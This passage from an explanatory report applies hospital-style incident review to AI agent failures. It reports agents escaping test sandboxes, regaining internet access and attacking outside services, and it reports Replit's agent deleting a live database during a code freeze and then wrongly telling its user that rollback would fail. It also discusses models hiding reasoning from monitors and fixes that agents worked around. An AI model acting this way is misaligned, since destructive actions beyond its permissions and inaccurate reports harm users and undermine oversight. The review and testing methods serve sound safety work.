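Outsiders cannot apply the culpability test here because OpenAI has not published what the researchers did. A deliberate leak could justify dismissal even in a just culture. But staff decide what to report based on what they believe happened to their colleagues, and Wang says that those who remain will be afraid to speak. OpenAI's review of its own processes depends on what those people are willing to say.

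### Whether a model can be blamed

Just culture protects people for two reasons. Punishing an honest mistake is unfair, and it teaches people to hide their mistakes.

Fairness matters only if a model can deserve blame, which depends on unsettled questions about machine minds. A reviewer does not need to answer those questions to choose between retraining the model, restricting its permissions and repairing its environment.

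A model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning traces can learn to hide it. A blameless policy towards models could therefore mean that developers would not train a model against the reasoning traces that reviewers use as evidence, though they could still train it to behave differently. The policy would protect the traces for the same reason that an airline protects a pilot's confidential report.

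The culpability test also has some use for models if it leads to a repair instead of a sanction. The question about illness and drugs does not apply. Reviewers can look at the rate of similar behaviour in earlier runs instead of a history of unsafe acts, and can check the trace for a knowing violation.

The substitution test is easier to apply to a model than to a person. Reviewers can put several other models in the same situation and count how many do the same thing. If most do, the situation needs fixing, and replacing the model will not be enough. If only the original model does, its training is the more likely cause.

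The July events offer a rough version of this test, since two models took part in the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a third unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator-level access to the package service. This suggests retiring the research model alone would not have solved the problem. The evidence is limited because the third model's agents built on the work of the others, and all three models came from one company and may share tendencies from training. About 500 of the agents on the message board never joined the attack, so the environment did not make the behaviour inevitable.

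### How blaming the model can protect managers

OpenAI's report attributes the models' behaviour in July to impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led agents away from their goals. Each of these describes the test or the agents. The explanation omits two decisions that people made, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, though the report covers both elsewhere.

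OpenAI has also called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No human directed the individual steps of the attack, but people at OpenAI chose to run the test, removed the safeguards, connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service and restarted the evaluations after the outage. California makes much the same argument in its complaint, which rejects the image of "rogue" AI.

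The complaint is also biased towards blaming the company, because a state cannot sue a model. The company could have foreseen that agents trained to hack might escape a weak sandbox, but it would have had much more difficulty foreseeing that hundreds of them would spend days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. A review that attributed everything to management would miss that behaviour.

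OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This argument applies the substitution test to a whole company. DT Next partly supports the comparison, reporting that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed models that escaped test environments. If other companies would have made the same decisions, those decisions probably stem from shared conditions, such as competition over release dates. But a reviewer cannot tell from those escapes how the other companies would have handled the alert of 27 June. Kokotajlo attributes the problem partly to OpenAI, citing very bad security and sloppy training, but adds that the other companies are not much better.

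In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. The airline had in effect treated the chatbot as responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Human operators can also be blamed. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Blaming a model is even more convenient, because no lawyer defends it and few people object when a company retires it.

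Reviewers can guard against this by adding to each sentence that has the model as its subject the human decision that made the action possible and the role of the person who made it. "Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July" would then continue "a day after OpenAI restarted the evaluations, while the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board." Naming the role instead of the person keeps the review close to the blameless tradition, and readers can still see which decision to examine next.

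## Corrective actions, worked through on a deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit's customers build software by describing it in plain language. The customer got his data back, so the damage was small. The case is still useful for working through a whole review because it happened in an ordinary product and led to changes that outsiders can partly check.

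### What happened at Replit

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with the agent and posted about it online. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after it received empty results from the database. Lemkin had not realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database.

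| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July | Lemkin writes that he built a prototype in a few hours |
| 17 July, probably | The agent deletes the live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything |
| 18 July | Lemkin announces the deletion |
| 19 July | He reports that he has restored the data with Replit's rollback feature, which the agent had told him would not work |
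| 20 July | He tries another freeze, and the agent breaks it within seconds; Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promises to separate test and live databases |

Even the date of the deletion is uncertain. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin dated it to 17 July, but the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page gives 18 July. In another post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he wondered whether the agent had deleted the database between his sessions, when nobody would have been watching.

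The best-known detail of the case is that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it isn't clear what the warnings were about. SaaStr links them to the code freeze. The Register quotes the remark just after describing a database of 4,000 people the agent had made up. If the warnings were about invented data, they don't show how often he repeated the instruction to freeze the code.

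### The missing evidence

Neither side appears to have published the records that a reviewer would ask for first:

- the full transcript, including the wording of the freeze and the text the model received just before the deletion
- any reasoning trace from that step
- the database log, with the commands, their times and the empty results that came before them
- the model's version and settings
- Replit's internal records on why test and live data were still together

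The public instead has screenshots of the agent's output, which describes "a catastrophic error in judgment". This is weak evidence because Lemkin's question already contained most of what the agent wrote in reply. According to Tom's Hardware, he had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent was also wrong about the rollback, one of the few things it wrote afterwards that anyone could check.

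That mistake has an explanation outside the model. Replit already had a rollback feature, and The Stack found that the company's quick-start guide said it covered database changes. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports. Lemkin described the agent as lying, but without the documentation, it could have given the same false answer by guessing.

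### Findings

With this evidence, a reviewer could defend the following findings.

| Category | Finding | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The agent tends to make changes during a freeze | Possible | Lemkin reported several cases, but nobody knows how often it complied |
| Disposition | It tends to run destructive commands after empty results | Undecidable | There is one event and no rerun |
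| Procedure use | It acted against an instruction to change nothing | Supported | Lemkin's posts and the screenshots agree |
| Procedure use | It recognised the freeze and knowingly broke it | Undecidable | This needs the input and trace from that step |
| Drift | The agent grew less careful during the project | Undecidable | Nobody has published a rate of violations per step |
| Drift | Lemkin got used to broken freezes | Possible | He wrote that he was keen to resume work even though the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes" |
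| Supervision | Nothing outside the model stopped the command | Supported | The agent had direct access to live data |
| Organisation | Replit kept test and live data in one database | Supported | SaaStr describes the arrangement, and Masad promised to end it |
| Organisation | Replit already knew that this was a risk | Possible | It seems to have announced a separation before the deletion |

The last finding depends on an earlier Replit post about safety features. Plushcap's summary lists separate databases for development and live use among them. *Replit App History*, from Neon, which supplied the databases, links to the same post and appears to predate the deletion. If so, the shared database was a latent condition that Replit was already working to fix. There is no public explanation of why the change had not reached Lemkin's app.

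Most of the supported findings concern the system around the agent. Reviewers don't need to know anything about the model's reasoning to establish that two versions of an app shared a database, and they can act on that finding while questions about the model's disposition remain open.

### Ranking the possible fixes

American hospitals can choose between corrective actions using the action hierarchy in *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. The hierarchy sorts actions into stronger, intermediate and weaker ones. An action ranks higher the less it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed the hierarchy in 2001 from a similar ranking in industrial safety.

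IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) gives the example of a patient who slid off a chair in the shower. The stronger action is a shower chair with secure straps, the intermediate one is extra staff for patients likely to fall, and the weaker one is retraining the nurses. Weaker actions are often necessary, but IHI considers them unlikely to be enough alone. It wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action.

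Applied to the Replit case, the hierarchy gives roughly this ranking.

| Action | Rank | Likely effect on the deletion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's power to change live data | Stronger | The command would have failed | The agent may find other credentials |
| Separate test data from live data | Stronger | The agent would have destroyed only test data | Changes still have to reach the live database somehow |
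| Require a person's approval | Intermediate at best | Lemkin might have refused, if he was there | People approve almost everything |
| Retrain the model | Intermediate if tested, otherwise weaker | The deletion would have been less likely | Some failures will remain |
| Edit the prompt | Weaker | Probably little | The freeze was already a written instruction |

Neither of the first two actions is enough alone, because an agent with the password to both databases can still destroy the live one, and an agent that loses access to the only database has nowhere to test its work.

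Human approval is a relatively weak corrective action. IHI rates a dose check as an intermediate action when two nurses calculate the dose independently, but as a weaker one when the second nurse only checks the first one's calculation. Someone approving an agent's command is usually only checking, like the second nurse. Claude Code users accept 93% of its approval requests, which shows how routine this can become. Approval is somewhat stronger if the software won't run the command without an answer. It would also help to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, and to show the consequences, such as "this will delete 1,206 records".

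Most of Replit's corrective actions came from the top of the table. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* announced separate databases, fuller rollback, better use of documentation by the agent and a planned chat-only mode in which the agent cannot change the project. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that chat-only mode would enforce a freeze. The mode would prevent changes only while the user stayed in it. A stronger version would be a freeze button that removes the agent's write permission until the user presses it again.

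### Where retraining belongs

Hospitals rank training low among corrective actions, for reasons that mostly don't apply to a model. If a hospital retrains only the nurse who made a mistake, the other nurses are just as likely to repeat it, and if it retrains everyone, some will leave and others will forget. When a developer retrains a model, every copy changes, and the change doesn't fade with time.

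A retrained model still fails at some rate. Suppose an agent deletes live data in one of every 1,000 sessions in which a query unexpectedly returns nothing, and retraining cuts this to one in 100,000. Over a million such sessions, deletions would fall from about 1,000 to about ten, but about ten customers would still lose a database. A database that rejects the delete command prevents the loss however often the agent tries, provided the agent has no other way to delete the data.

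Retraining can also have side effects, and the next version of the model may lose the improvement, much as a team can lose what it has learned when staff leave. A company that uses another developer's model may not be able to retrain it.

IHI's hierarchy ranks ordinary training as a weaker action, but simulation-based training with refresher sessions and observation as an intermediate one. By analogy, retraining a model could count as intermediate if the developer trains it on realistic simulated cases, measures the failure rate on new ones and repeats the measurement for every version. Without those tests, retraining belongs with the weaker actions, and even with them it shouldn't be the only protection against an irreversible loss.

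### A strong fix that failed within two days

The hierarchy was designed for people who make mistakes. A nurse who finds that a tube doesn't fit will normally stop, but some agents look for a way around the obstacle. OpenAI's repairs after the outage of 4 July 2026 show this difference.

OpenAI rebuilt its package service and restricted the requests that agents could send to it. These repairs were engineering controls, which would rank as stronger in the hierarchy, and at first they seemed to work. Just before 13:00 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again by another route.

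The repairs closed the route that the agents had used, but the agents could still reach a shared service with its own internet connection. Replit could make the same mistake by blocking the command that deleted Lemkin's data while leaving the agent able to write to the live database. Reviewers should ask whether an action removes the agent's ability to cause the harm or only closes the route it took last time.

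### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a broader plan in four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment training and incident response.

For containment, OpenAI is limiting outgoing connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk tests get no internet access, even indirectly, except for a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific purposes. Untrusted code must run inside isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so that a failure in one doesn't let the code out. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack these defences regularly. This part of the plan goes further than the July repairs because it assumes that agents will break into some services.

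The monitoring part extends automated checks of reasoning traces to training and testing, with the goal of covering every task in which a model can use tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

That default is probably the most important change to OpenAI's procedures. It would have required the on-call staff who let the 27 June run continue to have proof of a false alarm. The two half-hour limits add up to an hour, while the agents later took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

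The alignment part adds training examples about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders, and rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour and encourage honesty. OpenAI will also test models it does not intend to release, which closes an obvious gap because one of those models carried out most of the attack.

OpenAI is writing severity triggers for incident response, rules that specify which behaviour staff must escalate and what must happen at each level. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan will also define decision rights, meaning who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. A reviewer could then identify who was responsible for a decision like the restart of 7 July.

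The plan ranks well on the hierarchy because its first part changes the environment, but it is harder to follow up. IHI treats a review as failing if its actions have no completion dates or meaningful measures, or if a committee instead of one person is responsible for following them up. OpenAI's published plan has no completion dates and names no individual owners. Under the repeated heading "Changes made", it mixes finished work with tools still in development. OpenAI may keep a more precise version internally, but outsiders can't tell from the public one whether the work is on schedule.

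### The test of the production scaffold

OpenAI claimed that product safeguards could cut attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline, based on an evaluation it created after the July attack. The baseline runs used the simple, general system prompts that OpenAI uses for research models, and the comparison runs used the scaffold and system prompt from Codex.

OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary and doesn't publish the number of runs. If the baseline were 20%, for example, 1% of it would be 0.2%, and by the rule of three OpenAI would need about 1,500 runs without an attack to show that the rate was that low. OpenAI's description also uses the word "can", so the fall may have been typical or the best result.

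In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI ran its auto-review system on records of the July attack. The system uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged, and that number would affect how seriously people took its warnings.

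If the Codex result holds up, it seems at odds with the action hierarchy, which ranks a change of wording near the bottom. A written instruction had no visible effect on Replit's agent, yet a different prompt and scaffold may have prevented over 99% of the attacks in OpenAI's test. The hierarchy ranks fixes by how reliable they are when conditions change, so a weak action can still have a large average effect in the conditions where it was measured. A developer should use a prompt that works this well but still needs containment, because some tests of a model's maximum ability run with safeguards switched off.

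### Checking that an action worked

IHI distinguishes process measures, which confirm that the organisation carried out a corrective action, from outcome measures, which show whether the action helped. In its example, a hospital wants staff to clean their hands more often. For a process measure, observers could watch 100 patient encounters over a week and expect 95% compliance. An outcome measure would be a 20% fall in infections passed on by staff, which takes longer to establish.

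There is good evidence that Replit has restricted its agent's access to live databases. According to Replit's documentation as of November 2026, the agent cannot modify a live database and can only read a copy of it. To find out whether this has helped, one would need to compare how many customers lost live data through the agent before and after the change. Replit does not appear to have published either figure.

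A company doesn't have to wait for another accident to test its fix. Software engineers routinely turn a failure into a regression test, which they run after every change to make sure the old fault has not returned. For this case, Replit could rebuild Lemkin's app with invented data, declare a freeze, make the database return empty results and let the agent work. It should test the barrier and the model separately:

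1. **The barrier.** A tester uses the agent's own credentials to try to delete a live record. The database should refuse every time, and one success means that the fix has failed. This test doesn't depend on the model misbehaving.
2. **The model.** The agent runs the scenario many times, and the tester counts how often it attempts a forbidden change. With no attempts in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

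Both tests need variants, because an action that works only on the original incident may fail on a slightly different one. Replit's documentation suggests several. When a customer publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database also reach the live one. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but if a customer renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename, the data in it is lost. Changes could also reach a live database through a copied app, because some copies still shared a database with the original until Replit shut down those databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

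Testers should also vary the wording of the freeze, the length of the session and the reason a query returns nothing. They should withhold some variants from the people who write the prompt or train the model. Otherwise a good result may show only that the model has learned the test.

Recovery needs its own test because any barrier could fail. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on the Core plan can restore the live database to any point in the previous seven days. A tester could delete a practice database, restore it and count the missing records, then ask the agent whether a restore is possible. The agent's answer matters because a customer wrongly told that a restore is impossible could let the seven days pass and lose the data permanently.

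Finally, each action needs an owner who follows up on a set date. *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, an American association of healthcare risk managers, recommends a meeting within 60 days of the last review meeting, and audits to confirm that the change has lasted 12 to 18 months. AI products change too quickly for set dates to be enough, so the owner should also repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the agent's permissions.

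Insurers could give companies another reason to follow up, because an insurer that will pay for the next deletion has an interest in whether the fix is still in place. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim and use the lessons to improve their advice and underwriting.

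Customers can undo a fix too. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user accepted the reasons for separate databases but found the separation "a little annoying" and asked how to go back to the old arrangement. Others suggested connecting the live app to the test database, or having the agent write a script to copy test data into the live one. An audit of only Replit's default settings would miss both workarounds, so the reviewer should also count the live apps that still use a database the agent can change.
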